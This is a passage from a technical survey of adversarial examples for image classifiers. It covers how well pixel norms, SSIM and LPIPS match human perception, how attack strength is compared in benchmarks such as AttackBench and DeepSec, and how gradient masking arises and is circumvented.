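At the same L2 size of 6, people were right 89% of the time with one kind of perturbation and 57% with the other. The hand-edited digits almost always misled people, even though slightly fewer pixels were changed on average than in the JSMA digits.

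However, the CIFAR-10 perturbations were large. An L2 size of 6 is twelve times the usual limit of 0.5, and an L∞ size of 0.1 is about three times the usual 8/255. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that a lower threshold might rule out perturbations that fool people. Labels are also a crude measure of visibility, because a participant can clearly see the noise and still choose the right label.

### Stopping at the first visible difference

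Sen and colleagues avoided both problems by letting participants adjust the strength of the change themselves. They used three ImageNet photographs, of a panda, a macaw and a cat, at 299 by 299 pixels, and ten directions of change for each. Eight of the directions changed a fixed set of colour values, all by the same number of levels, a. Values below 128 went up and the others went down, so none left the valid range. The sets were:

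- one red value, either at the centre or at a random position;
- 288 values, arranged as scattered red values, as all three colours of 96 scattered pixels, as red values around the animal's eyes, or as a rectangle of 8 by 12 pixels;
- a square of 101 by 101 pixels, which has 30,603 values;
- all 268,203 values.

The other two directions came from FGSM and PGD attacks on Inception v3. Participants pressed an arrow key to strengthen the change and stopped as soon as the picture looked different from the original. They could go back, or give up if they saw no difference at a strength of 128.

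Four of the 34 trials tested attention. In these, heavy noise suddenly appeared at step 20, and Sen and colleagues excluded anyone who stopped outside steps 18 to 22 in any of the four. They recruited 68 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and kept 42.

If a norm matched human perception, people would begin to notice changes to a given photograph at about the same norm value, whatever the direction of the change. The table shows three comparisons, with median sizes on the 0-to-255 scale.

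| Norm | Photograph | One change, when noticed | Another change, when noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | panda | FGSM: 1,068,581 | 96 scattered pixels: 8,928 |
| L2 | macaw | PGD: 1,049 | all values: 4,402 |
| L∞ | cat | 8 by 12 rectangle: 35 | 101 by 101 square: 12 |

L0 also fails to match human perception, because it counts how many values changed, regardless of how much. People notice a change only once it reaches a certain strength, but making the same values change more leaves L0 the same.

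These comparisons leave open whether some other norm would work. Sen and colleagues closed this gap with an argument that covers every norm at once. If s values each change by a levels, then

‖δ‖ₚ = a · s^(1/p)

Two patterns with the same s therefore have the same size under every norm if and only if they have the same a. If any of these norms matched human perception, people would notice both patterns at the same strength. On the cat, people noticed 288 red values at a median strength of 62 when the values were scattered, but at 37 when they were around the eyes. On the panda, they noticed 288 scattered red values at 57.5, but all three colours of 96 scattered pixels (also 288 values) at 31. Both differences are far too large to be due to chance. An Lp norm does not depend on where a value lies in the picture or which other values belong to the same pixel, but both evidently affect what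 people notice.

People also noticed the large square on the panda at a lower average strength than a change to the whole picture (6.5 levels compared with 9.9). At equal strength, the change to the whole picture is larger under every norm except L∞, where the two are equal. Sen and colleagues suggest that the square's edge made it easier to notice.

### The norm that fits best

A norm that doesn't match human perception exactly can still be a useful approximation. To find the best one, Sen and colleagues took all the images at which participants had stopped and divided each image's distance from the original by the original's distance from a black image. They then measured how much these ratios varied for each norm. They varied least for the 3-norm, which adds up the cubes of the changes and takes the cube root.

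The two patterns from the L∞ comparison on the cat show why a norm between L2 and L∞ matches human perception well. The table gives the size of each pattern at its median strength, which is 35 levels for the rectangle and 12 for the square.

| Norm | 8 by 12 rectangle | 101 by 101 square | Square divided by rectangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 10,080 | 367,236 | 36 |
| L2 | 594 | 2,099 | 3.5 |
| 3-norm | 231 | 375 | 1.6 |
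| L∞ | 35 | 12 | 0.34 |

For this pair alone, a p of about 4.4 would make the sizes equal, so the best norm depends on which patterns the experiment includes. It also depends on the scaling, because a measure would show little variation if it gave every altered image a small distance compared with that of a black image. The result is better evidence against L1 and L∞ than for p = 3.

The study used only three photographs, all of animals, and only two of its ten directions came from attacks. Participants knew that a change was coming and had seen the original, which may not be true of someone checking images in practice. These limits hardly affect the refutation, because one clear counterexample is enough, but they make it hard to say how badly norms perform on ordinary adversarial examples.

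### PSNR, SSIM, CIEDE2000 and LPIPS

Researchers often report other measures alongside the norms or in place of them. The simplest is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels. For an image with n values whose brightest value is 1, it is

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(n / ‖δ‖₂²)

A higher PSNR means a smaller perturbation. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple Perturbation Attack*, point out that PSNR is basically L2. The formula confirms that PSNR ranks perturbations exactly as L2 does for images of the same resolution.

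The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two images window by window. With means μ and μ′, standard deviations σ and σ′, and covariance c, it is

SSIM = (2μμ′ + C₁)/(μ² + μ′² + C₁) · (2σσ′ + C₂)/(σ² + σ′² + C₂) · (c + C₃)/(σσ′ + C₃)

The three factors compare brightness, contrast and pattern. The small constants C₁ to C₃ keep the fractions stable when a window is nearly uniform. Identical images have an SSIM of 1.

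SSIM also has clear failures. Sharif and colleagues found an SSIM of only 0.36 between an image of a horse and a slightly rotated or shifted copy. A portrait scored 0.95 against a copy with another actor's face, but 0.87 against a copy with random noise.

CIEDE2000 measures the difference between two colours by combining their differences in lightness, strength of colour and hue, weighted so that equal scores look about equally different. It suits attacks that change colours, but it compares one pixel at a time and so doesn't account for patterns or edges. *Anti-I2V* (2026), which adds perturbations to photographs to protect them from video generators, argues that changes in a perceptual colour space can be less noticeable and still lower PSNR and SSIM. Its own method has the lowest SSIM of the six it compares, at 0.80. Only a test with people could show whether that score reflects a noticeable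 perturbation or a flaw in SSIM.

Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS), by Richard Zhang and others, compares what a neural network computes from the two images:

1. Run both images through the network and record the outputs of several layers.
2. At each position in each layer, rescale the list of outputs to length 1.
3. Divide each layer's outputs by the square root of the number of positions, so that large layers don't dominate.
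4. Join all the outputs into one long list, φ(x), and compute d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂.

*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) uses a version of LPIPS that takes a square root as its final step. *R-LPIPS* (2023) omits the square root, so a distance of 0.5 in the first version is 0.25 in the second. The original LPIPS also has weights fitted to human judgements. LPIPS values from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same version and network.

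The next table gives three of these measures for attacks on CIFAR-10. Tran and colleagues attacked a network trained against L1, L2 and L∞ perturbations together, with budgets of 12, 0.5 and 0.03, and measured only successful attacks.

| Attack | PSNR (higher is closer) | SSIM (higher is closer) | LPIPS (lower is closer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L1 | 31.60 | 0.963 | 0.0073 |
| PGD, L2 | 40.89 | 0.995 | 0.0012 |
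| PGD, L∞ | 31.16 | 0.958 | 0.0071 |
| AutoAttack, L1 | 30.98 | 0.958 | 0.0117 |
| AutoAttack, L2 | 40.89 | 0.995 | 0.0013 |
| AutoAttack, L∞ | 30.75 | 0.954 | 0.0079 |

The L2 attacks rank first by a wide margin on all three measures, mostly because of the budgets. Their PSNR of 40.89 follows directly from an L2 size of 0.5, while the L1 and L∞ perturbations have L2 sizes of about 1.5.

The L1 and L∞ attacks are harder to rank. The L1 images are slightly closer to the originals by PSNR and SSIM, but the L∞ images are closer by LPIPS, clearly so for AutoAttack. Tran and colleagues found the L1 images easy to spot because of their stray, oddly coloured pixels. This agrees with the LPIPS result, but they judged the images by eye.

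### Ratings of adversarial images

Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, tested such measures against laboratory ratings. They applied six gradient attacks at five strengths each to twelve ImageNet photographs. Eighteen people saw each of the 360 results beside its original and rated the damage from 1 (very annoying) to 5 (imperceptible). The table gives the strength of the rank correlation between each measure and the average ratings, where 1 would mean that both put the images in the same order of damage.

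| Measure | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Most Apparent Distortion, an older quality measure | 0.973 |
| PSNR | 0.958 |
| L2 | 0.958 |
| SSIM | 0.939 |
| L0 | 0.915 |
| L∞ | 0.645 |

Fezza and colleagues conclude that Lp norms are unsuitable, but their results support this only for L∞. L2 tied for second place among the 18 measures they tested. Its rank correlation with human judgments is the same as PSNR's because both measures rank images of the same size in the same order.

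The attacks ranged from invisible to very annoying, so most measures that grow with attack strength will correlate well with the ratings. The study also doesn't test how well L2 matches people's perception of rotations or colour changes, because all six attacks add patterns of noise.

### Attacks bounded by LPIPS

Laidlaw and colleagues measured the size of the perturbation δ with LPIPS, a distance computed by a neural network, instead of a norm. Their attacks maximise the difference of logits subject to d(x, x + δ) ≤ ε, where d is the LPIPS distance. This optimisation is harder than in an Lp attack because the constraint contains a neural network.

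Perceptual projected gradient descent (PPGD) looks for the steepest step that changes the LPIPS features by at most η. If g is the gradient of the loss and the matrix J contains the rates at which the features φ change with each pixel value, the step is proportional to (JᵀJ)⁻¹g. The attack approximates this step without computing the full matrix, then projects the image back within the limit. The Lagrangian perceptual attack (LPA) uses a penalty instead and maximises

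max Zᵢ − Z_y − λ · max(0, d(x, x + δ) − ε)

with the first maximum taken over the wrong classes. It tries up to five rounds with λ starting at 0.01, and multiplies λ by ten whenever a round ends outside the limit.

To test which changes people notice, the study used pairs of images from a 100-class version of ImageNet. Participants saw each image for a second, with a blank screen for a quarter of a second in between, and answered whether the two were the same. The study collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. The table gives the share of altered pairs that participants called different at three limits for each attack. They also called 4.1% of identical pairs different.

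| Attack | Limits | Called different |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ (levels out of 255) | 2, 4, 8 | 7%, 11%, 39% |
| L2 (0-to-1 scale) | 2.4, 4.7, 9.4 | 8%, 12%, 51% |
| JPEG coefficients | 0.0625, 0.125, 0.25 | 6%, 16%, 51% |
| stAdv | 0.025, 0.05, 0.1 | 8%, 17%, 37% |
| ReColorAdv | 0.03, 0.06, 0.12 | 14%, 42%, 75% |
| PPGD | 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 7%, 9%, 25% |
| LPA | 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 14%, 27%, 45% |

At the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255, most people missed the change at a glance, while at 8/255 people answered "different" more than a third of the time. These perturbations may be more visible than most, because Laidlaw and colleagues made them against classifiers trained to resist the same attack.

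For each attack and limit, the share of image pairs in which people noticed a difference had a correlation of 0.94 with the pairs' average LPIPS distance, computed with features from AlexNet. Even LPIPS with an untrained network gave a better correlation than L2.

LPIPS was also useful for training. A classifier trained on LPIPS-bounded attacks was 32.5% accurate when the attacker could choose the best of the L∞, L2, JPEG, stAdv and ReColorAdv attacks for each image, compared with 12.3% for one trained against L2 attacks and 0.5% for one trained against L∞ attacks. LPA still reduced the LPIPS-trained classifier's accuracy to 2.4%.

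### Why network features failed in one study and worked in another

Sen and colleagues also tested distances between network features, which matched human perception less well than any pixel norm. For the macaw image, the median feature distance at which people noticed the change was 1.8 for scattered red values and 13.6 for PGD.

They did not test LPIPS, however. They used only the last hidden layer of Inception v3, which feeds directly into the choice of label, whereas LPIPS also compares earlier layers position by position. Their FGSM and PGD images were also designed to fool Inception v3. An attack that changes a network's answer has to change its last hidden layer a lot, even if people can barely see the change to the image. Laidlaw and colleagues, by contrast, measured distances with AlexNet and attacked a different network.

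The two studies also set different standards. Sen and colleagues required the distance at the threshold to be the same for every kind of change, while LPIPS's correlation of 0.94 between group averages shows only that attacks with larger distances tend to be more visible. At the same LPIPS limit of 0.5, people noticed 9% of PPGD's changes and 27% of LPA's. Part of this gap may arise because PPGD doesn't always use the full distance allowed, but the gap is still a reason to doubt that one LPIPS threshold would separate visible changes from invisible ones.

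An attacker can also fool the network that computes a learned distance. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) reports that imperceptible perturbations often reverse a metric's ranking of which images are more alike, without changing people's judgement. An attack limited by LPIPS distance may also find visible changes that LPIPS scores as small.

*R-LPIPS* fits the weights of LPIPS with adversarial training to make it more robust. *LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) builds a measure from layers that can't enlarge the difference between two inputs, which makes it possible to prove a limit on how far a perturbation can shift the result. This guarantee holds within an L2 ball, so it depends on one of the norms that perceptual measures were supposed to replace.

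### Recent studies and current practice

A person, rather than a formula, can also judge how close two images are. In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar, 2019), a search algorithm generates a small set of altered images, a person picks those that look closest to the original, and the algorithm builds the next set from these. Around ten choices were enough to find a misclassified image. The method needs a person for every image, so it is impractical for testing a model on thousands of images.

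Most recent work still uses L∞ budgets, but the visibility of changes can vary a lot within the same budget. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) compares four attacks on vision-language models, all with a budget of 16/255. In its user study, ten participants each saw 40 images, ten from each attack, and picked the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the images from AnyAttack, 54% from SSA-CWA and about 30% each from M-Attack and M-Attack-V2.

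In a separate test, participants labelled single images as altered or clean. They detected 42% of M-Attack-V2's images at 16/255 and 27.4% at 8/255. These rates are meaningful only alongside the rate of false alarms (clean images labelled as altered), which was higher in the 8/255 test.

Attacks without an Lp limit are not necessarily harder to see. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) tested three attacks that change colours and three that use diffusion models, with 346 participants. An attack counted as imperceptible if participants' average rating of how modified its images looked was within a set tolerance of the rating for real photographs. All six attacks failed this test. Participants were first screened for colour blindness, which would have made the colour attacks seem harder to see than they were.

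Some authors now avoid the word "imperceptible". *RAID* (2025), a set of adversarial images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, reports an average SSIM of 0.85 at 8/255, 0.63 at 16/255 and 0.47 at 32/255, and doesn't claim that people can't see the changes. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) compares its perturbations with ordinary edits. At 8/255, the perturbations have an average LPIPS of 0.067, close to the 0.074 for cropping two pixels and resizing, and well above the 0.006 for re-saving the picture as a high-quality JPEG.

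Other papers report many measures at once. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) uses nine, because single measures can disagree and can be attacked. Sharif and colleagues had already explained why adding measures may not help. If a change must score well on every measure to count as invisible, a slight rotation that people overlook will be rejected when any one measure rates it as large. If one good score is enough, a visible change will pass when any one measure rates it as small. They therefore recommended testing with people as well. Researchers do this only sometimes, according to the survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025).

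## Measuring and comparing the strength of attacks

For a given measure of perturbation size, one attack is stronger than another if it causes more errors with perturbations of the same size or needs smaller ones to cause an error. These two criteria can rank attacks differently, and papers differ in many other choices too. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) write in *AttackBench* that every new attack is reported to outperform its predecessors, but each time with different models, settings and limits on computation.

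### What the usual measures hide

Let dᵢ be the size of the smallest perturbation that an attack finds for image i, with dᵢ = 0 if the model already misclassifies the image and dᵢ = ∞ if the attack fails. The success rate at a budget ε is the share of images with dᵢ ≤ ε, and the robustness curve plots the remaining share against ε.

The mean and median summarise the dᵢ, the sizes of the smallest successful perturbations the attack found for each image i. The area under the whole robustness curve equals the mean of the dᵢ, because each of the N images adds 1/N to the curve's height until ε reaches dᵢ. If the curve stops at a budget ε₀, the area is the mean of min(dᵢ, ε₀). In both cases, a smaller area means a stronger attack.

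Suppose a model classifies four images correctly. Attack A changes their labels with perturbations of size 1, 2, 5 and 6, and attack B needs 2, 3, 3 and 4 on the same images in the same order.

| Measure | Attack A | Attack B | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate at ε = 2 | 50% | 25% | A |
| Success rate at ε = 4 | 50% | 100% | B |
| Mean size | 3.5 | 3 | B |
| Median size | 3.5 | 3 | B |
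| Area under the curve up to ε = 4 | 2.75 | 3 | A |

A success rate at one perturbation budget ε doesn't show how well an attack works at other budgets. If two attacks rank differently depending on ε, a researcher could make either look stronger by choosing which ε to report.

One hard image can dominate the mean perturbation size, and one failure makes it infinite. Averaging only over successes rewards an attack for failing on difficult images, as it does with query counts. The median is the budget at which the success rate reaches 50%, so it doesn't show how the attack does on the harder half of the images. For example, attack A's median would still be 3.5 if it failed on its last image.

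The robustness curve contains all of these numbers, but the curves of two attacks can cross, in which case neither attack is stronger at every budget. The curves of two models can also cross. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) ranked 20 CIFAR-10 models by their accuracy under the standard suite AutoAttack at a range of L2 budgets, and 17 of the models changed rank by at least five places as the budget varied. The area under the curve gives a single number for comparing such cases, but it doesn't show whether an attack is strong at small budgets or large ones.

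*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends plotting accuracy against perturbation size rather than reporting single success rates. It adds a second curve, of accuracy against the number of attack steps. On that curve, a model that withstands an attack until step 100 looks more resistant than one that fails by step 10. But most attackers who can compute 10 steps could also compute 100, so the second curve is more useful for judging how efficient an attack is than how robust a model is.

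### The optimality score

AttackBench compares each attack with the best result that any of the tested attacks achieved. For each image, it takes the smallest perturbation that any attack found, and it draws a robustness curve from these minimum sizes. If ε₀ is the budget at which this best-of-all curve reaches zero, the score of an attack on one model is

optimality = (clean accuracy × ε₀ − area of the attack) / (clean accuracy × ε₀ − area of the best-of-all)

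with both areas measured up to ε₀. The product of clean accuracy and ε₀ is the area that an attack would leave if it never succeeded within ε₀. A useless attack therefore scores 0, and an attack that finds the smallest known perturbation for every image scores 1. Averaging over models gives the attack's global score.

In the example, the smallest sizes are 1, 2, 3 and 4, so ε₀ is 4. The three areas are

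- attack A: (1 + 2 + 4 + 4) / 4 = 2.75
- attack B: (2 + 3 + 3 + 4) / 4 = 3
- best of both: (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) / 4 = 2.5

A scores (4 − 2.75) / (4 − 2.5) = 0.83 and B scores (4 − 3) / (4 − 2.5) = 0.67. A scores higher, although its mean and median are worse, because its two failures at sizes 5 and 6 both count as 4.

The hardest image determines ε₀, which makes the score sensitive to the choice of images. If a fifth image is added on which both attacks need a size of 8, the areas become 4.4 for A, 4 for B and 3.6 for the best of both, so A scores (8 − 4.4) / (8 − 3.6) = 0.82 and B scores 0.91. This reverses the order of the two attacks, even though they perform equally on the new image. A very hard image also pushes all scores towards 1, because the product of clean accuracy and ε₀ is then much larger than the areas. Two attacks that score 97% and 99% may therefore differ noticeably in perturbation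 size on typical images.

### How AttackBench ran the attacks

Cinà and colleagues took 20 attacks from six public libraries and, where possible, from the original authors' code. Counted separately for each norm, these came to 102 implementations: 6 for L0, 21 for L1, 42 for L2 and 33 for L∞. They ran all 102 on five CIFAR-10 models and 35 of them on four ImageNet models, which makes 5 × 102 + 4 × 35 = 650 combinations, although the paper reports 815. The paper also lists 22 attacks instead of 20, probably because the list includes JSMA and SparseFool, which are missing from the CIFAR-10 results.

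One model for each dataset had no defence. Of the other CIFAR-10 models, two were adversarially trained, one had a certified defence, and one masked its gradients. The other three ImageNet models were adversarially trained. The test images were the whole CIFAR-10 test set and 5,000 ImageNet photographs.

Each attack could use at most 2,000 passes per image, counting forward and backward passes together, which is enough for 1,000 ordinary gradient steps. A wrapper around the model counted the passes. Once an attack reached the limit, the wrapper returned only correct predictions and zero gradients, so the attack could finish without crashing but could make no further progress. The wrapper also stored the smallest successful perturbation from the whole run, because some implementations return the last one instead.

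The benchmark ran fixed-budget attacks such as APGD at ten perturbation budgets per image to find the smallest one that worked. It doubled the budget after a failure and halved it after a success until it had an upper and a lower bound, then continued with a binary search. The ten runs shared 1,000 gradient steps, so each could use about 100. Searching for the smallest budget this way is harder than the task these attacks were designed for, since someone who only wants to know a model's accuracy at 8/255 could give APGD all 1,000 steps at that budget.

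The table shows the attacks with the best global scores. PDPGD (primal-dual proximal gradient descent) is a minimum-norm attack by Matyasko and Chau.

| Norm | CIFAR-10, best | CIFAR-10, second | ImageNet, best | ImageNet, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | σ-zero, 98.4% | FMN | σ-zero, 99.8% | FMN |
| L1 | PDPGD, 93.2% | L1-APGD | L1-APGD, 98.0% | PDPGD |
| L2 | DDN, 92.9% | APGD | DDN, at least 98.1% | targeted APGD |
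| L∞ | targeted APGD, 97.6% | APGD | targeted APGD, 99.2% | PDPGD |

Only σ-zero had a wide lead on CIFAR-10, ahead of FMN at 85.3%. APGD tied with DDN at 92.9% under L2 and was 0.1 points behind its targeted version under L∞. No attack reached 100% in any norm, so even the leaders missed smaller perturbations that another attack found. Speed can matter more than a small difference in score. On ImageNet, for example, L1-APGD beat PDPGD by 0.7 points but took three times as long.

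Nearly all the leading attacks rescale the gradient before each step, and most shorten their steps as the run goes on. Members of the benchmark's own team devised several of the leading attacks, including σ-zero (Cinà), DDN (Rony) and FMN (Pintor). Others can easily check the ranking because the code is public and all the attacks have the same limit on passes, but replication by an independent group would be better evidence.

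An attack's average score across models can hide a very low score on one of them. Under the L2 norm, one library's version of FAB scored between 86% and 97% on four of the CIFAR-10 models but only 1.2% on the model with masked gradients. It still changed the label of 98.2% of the images on that model, but it needed far larger perturbations than other attacks did, so a success rate with no limit on perturbation size would not have revealed the problem.

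Some of the low scores look unreliable. Under L2, the APGD implementation in the TorchAttacks library stopped after one forward pass and no backward passes, and its success rates match the share of images that the models misclassify without any attack. Its score should be 0 by the formula, but the published L2 scores range from 56% to 71%. The benchmark evidently treats failures in a way that the formula doesn't describe. This should have little effect on the scores of attacks that succeed on nearly every image, including all those in the table above.

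### One attack, several results

Two implementations of the same attack can differ more in score than two different attacks. On CIFAR-10 under L1, APGD scored 90.9% with its original code and 25.6% with the version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART). By default, ART's version starts from five random points and the original from one. The extra starts used up the test's limit of 2,000 passes on large perturbation budgets, so the search ended before it could try smaller ones. Without that limit, ART's setting would be harmless or even helpful.

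*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), a later summary of the benchmark, attributes the 90.9% to a different library, AdvLib. This contradicts the original paper's results for individual models, which average about 91% for the original code and 81% for AdvLib.

On ImageNet, the original APGD code did worse than AdvLib's version, scoring 36.2% against 95.9% under L2 and 39.1% against 97% under L∞. Cinà and colleagues point out that the original uses cross-entropy loss by default, while AdvLib uses the difference-of-logits ratio. The loss is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because on CIFAR-10 the same two versions were within 11 points of each other on every model in both norms. The benchmark has no run in which only the loss differs.

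Some differences in score depend on what counts as a valid result. AdvLib contains two versions of DDN, one of which apparently doesn't round pixel values to 256 levels. On one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, that version scored 98.0% and the other 82.4%. The benchmark requires pixel values between 0 and 1 but doesn't require them to be values that an ordinary image file can store, so the version without rounding has an advantage.

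Some versions of FAB and the Carlini-Wagner attack compute the gradients of two logits separately and then subtract them, which takes two backward passes when one is enough. Foolbox's L0 version of FMN crashed during projection, and TorchAttacks' version of DeepFool crashed on certain labels.

AttackBench ran every attack with its default settings, apart from changes needed to fit the limit on passes. Many people use attack libraries this way, but it may underrate attacks that depend on tuning. The benchmark covers only gradient attacks and counts any wrong label as a success. On models with masked gradients, all of these attacks may miss small perturbations that a query attack would find. The best-of-all curve and every score are then too high. Adding a stronger attack to the pool lowers the scores of the others, so scores from different dates aren't strictly comparable.

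### Taking attacks apart

*The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2022) splits known attacks into interchangeable parts. Each attack has a "surface", which determines the direction of each step, and a "traveler", which moves the image. A surface combines one of four losses, one of three saliency maps (rules for weighting the pixels) and one of three norms. A traveler combines one of four optimisers with an optional random start and the optional use of Carlini and Wagner's tanh variables. This gives 4 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 576 attacks, of which eight were already known, including PGD, JSMA and DeepFool.

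They measured each attack by the area between its accuracy curve and that of an ideal attack, the Pareto Ensemble Attack. At each budget, the ensemble uses whichever attack leaves the lowest accuracy. It uses that attack on every image, whereas AttackBench's best-of-all can choose a different one for each image. Suppose that attack B in the earlier example had needed its four sizes in the reverse order, 4, 3, 3 and 2. At a budget of 3, the better single attack would still leave one of the four images correctly classified, so robust accuracy under the Pareto ensemble would be 25%, while choosing the better attack for each image would reduce it to zero.

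Their budget can also include computing time:

budget = ‖δ‖ + θ · time

with θ between 0 and 2. This penalises attacks that need a gradient for every class, such as DeepFool and JSMA. But a sum of distance and time has no natural scale, and the time depends on the hardware, so it's hard to say which θ describes a real attacker.

Sheatsley and colleagues first compared the attacks on MNIST by the budget each needed to push accuracy below 1%. DeepFool and FAB ranked among the worst because they never got accuracy below 1%, so their required budget was counted as infinite. Yet their curves of accuracy against perturbation dropped almost vertically at close to zero perturbation. This was one reason the researchers used the area under the curve instead.

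No attack was best at every budget. Rankings carried over poorly from one norm to another, and the CIFAR-10 ranking had little in common with those for the other six datasets. The ten best L2 attacks on an ordinary MNIST network had a median rank of 445 out of 576 on an adversarially trained one. That fall into the bottom quarter is hard to dismiss, although ranks can exaggerate such changes because many of the attacks share most of their parts and the L2 curves on MNIST lay close together.

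Sheatsley and colleagues also tested which parts of an attack help. Attacks did worse with the tanh variables in all 86 statistically significant comparisons involving them, which fits Carlini and Wagner's own experiment. Adam won half of the 503 significant comparisons between optimisers, more than any of the other three, but few of the leading attacks in AttackBench use it. Only three of the study's seven datasets contain images, and the rest describe phishing sites, network traffic or malware, so its general conclusions may not hold for image classifiers.

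### The DeepSec dispute

In 2019, Ling and others published DeepSec, a platform that tested 16 attacks against 13 defences. In *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*, Carlini (2019) examined four of the attack implementations and one defence, and found significant flaws in all five. The table compares the success rates of DeepSec's attacks on MNIST with those of other versions of the same attacks.

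| Attack | DeepSec | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.3 | 30.4% | 66% (Carlini's code, same model) |
| JSMA | 76% | 95% (official code) |
| Basic iterative method, ε = 0.3 | 75.6% | 100% (earlier work) |
| PGD, ε = 0.3 | 82.4% | 100% (earlier work) |

DeepSec compared the success rates of two attacks over different sets of images, which made the comparison meaningless. It reported that a one-step attack aimed at the least likely class succeeded 39% of the time against an adversarially trained network, and that the iterated version succeeded only 16.3% of the time. But it had first run both attacks on an undefended network and kept only the images that fooled it, which left 134 of 1,000 images for the one-step attack and all 1,000 for the iterated one. The one-step attack therefore fooled the defended network on about 52 images, and the iterated attack fooled it on 163.

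The same procedure undermined the results for defences. DeepSec made its adversarial examples on the undefended network and replayed them against each defence, so it measured how well the examples transferred, although the paper described the test as white-box.

DeepSec ranked defences by their average accuracy over all attacks. An attacker can choose the attack that works best, so a model that withstands 19 attacks but always fails against the twentieth has an average robustness of 95% and no robustness against someone who knows all twenty. The average also combined attacks under different norms, with half of its weight on L∞ attacks, 45% on L2 and 5% on L0.

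An attack on an MNIST classifier succeeded less often with an L∞ budget of 0.6 than with 0.2. Every perturbation within the smaller budget is also within the larger one, so this result should have revealed a fault immediately.

DeepSec gave no error bars. When Carlini ran its FGSM code 16 times, the success rate averaged 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. If two attacks both vary that much, single runs can differ by 15 points through chance alone.

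### What a paper must report

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give a checklist for testing defences, and warn against following it mechanically. Much of it applies equally to comparisons of attacks. Together with the problems described above, it suggests that numbers from different papers are comparable only if both papers state:

- the norm, the pixel scale, the image resolution and, for L0, whether the count is of pixels or colour values;
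- the exact model and its clean accuracy, preferably with the parameters available for download;
- which images the test used, and whether the success rate includes images that the model already misclassified (conventions differ);
- whether any wrong label counted as a success or only a chosen one;
- the whole robustness curve, up to the budget at which the attack succeeds on every image, or else the mean or median size and how failures enter into it;
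- the code and version of each attack, all its settings, including the loss, step size and number of random starts, and how the researchers chose them;
- the number of forward and backward passes, including those spent on restarts and on searching for a budget or penalty;
- whether the altered images were rounded to ordinary pixel values before the final test;
- the variation between repeated runs, if the attack or the model involves chance.

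If a paper uses several attacks on one model, it should count an image as robust only if all of them fail on it. Reporting only the most successful attack's result is less informative, though Carlini and colleagues say the two figures are often close in practice.

"On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness" (2019) recommends checking that an attack has converged by doubling its number of steps. If the success rate rises, the original number was too small. White-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet at 8/255 usually converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, but attacks on some defences have needed a million.

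Two models can sometimes be compared fairly even if one is attacked with more computation than the other. More passes can reveal smaller perturbations but can't undo the ones already found, so a measured robustness curve can only move down. Scionis and colleagues used this to save computation when they tested one CIFAR-10 model with 12,000 passes per image under L∞ and another with only 4,000. The second model's curve was already below the first's at every perturbation size, so another 8,000 passes could not have narrowed the gap.

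## Standard attack suites and the robustness they report

When an attack fails on an image, either no adversarial example exists within the budget or the search missed it. The accuracy figure is the same in both cases. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective.

A proof can show that no attack within a given budget will make a network misclassify an image, which a failed attack can't show. The public leaderboard RobustBench lists one small CIFAR-10 network whose training makes such proofs practical. At an L∞ budget of 8/255, the proof covers 32.24% of the test images, and the best attack leaves 32.64% correctly classified, so the true robust accuracy lies between those two figures. But this network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. For nearly all the more accurate models,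 researchers have only the upper limit on robust accuracy that attacks provide.

### How gradients come to be masked

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) described several ways a defence can mask its gradients and how to get around each.

Some defences contain a step without a useful derivative, such as rounding every pixel value to one of 16 levels before classifying the image. A small change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. The attacker can keep the rounding in the forward pass and treat it in the backward pass as if it returned its input unchanged. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but still useful. This technique is called the backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).

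Other defences add randomness, for instance by resizing each image by a random factor. A gradient computed on one random draw may not help on the next, so the attacker averages gradients over many draws, as Expectation over Transformation does for viewpoints and lighting.

Gradients can also vanish or explode in a long computation. If an image passes through 20 stages and each stage shrinks the gradient to a tenth, the gradient at the pixels is 10⁻²⁰ of its original size. The attacker then has to replace the long computation with a shorter one that gives similar results.

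Defenders often mask gradients unintentionally. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) cites a finding by Li and others that even TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, masks gradients under some training settings.

Masked gradients often produce results that make no sense for a competent attack:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterated one, although more steps should make the search stronger.
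- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one, although an attacker with full access could simply ignore the extra information. Papernot and colleagues' network, which their surrogate fooled more often than its own gradients did, is an example.
- The success rate stays below 100% even with an unlimited ε, although the attacker could then replace the image with a picture of something else.

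A defence that shows none of these signs may still have masked gradients, because all the attacks in the test may fail for the same reason.

### The re-evaluations of 2018 and 2020

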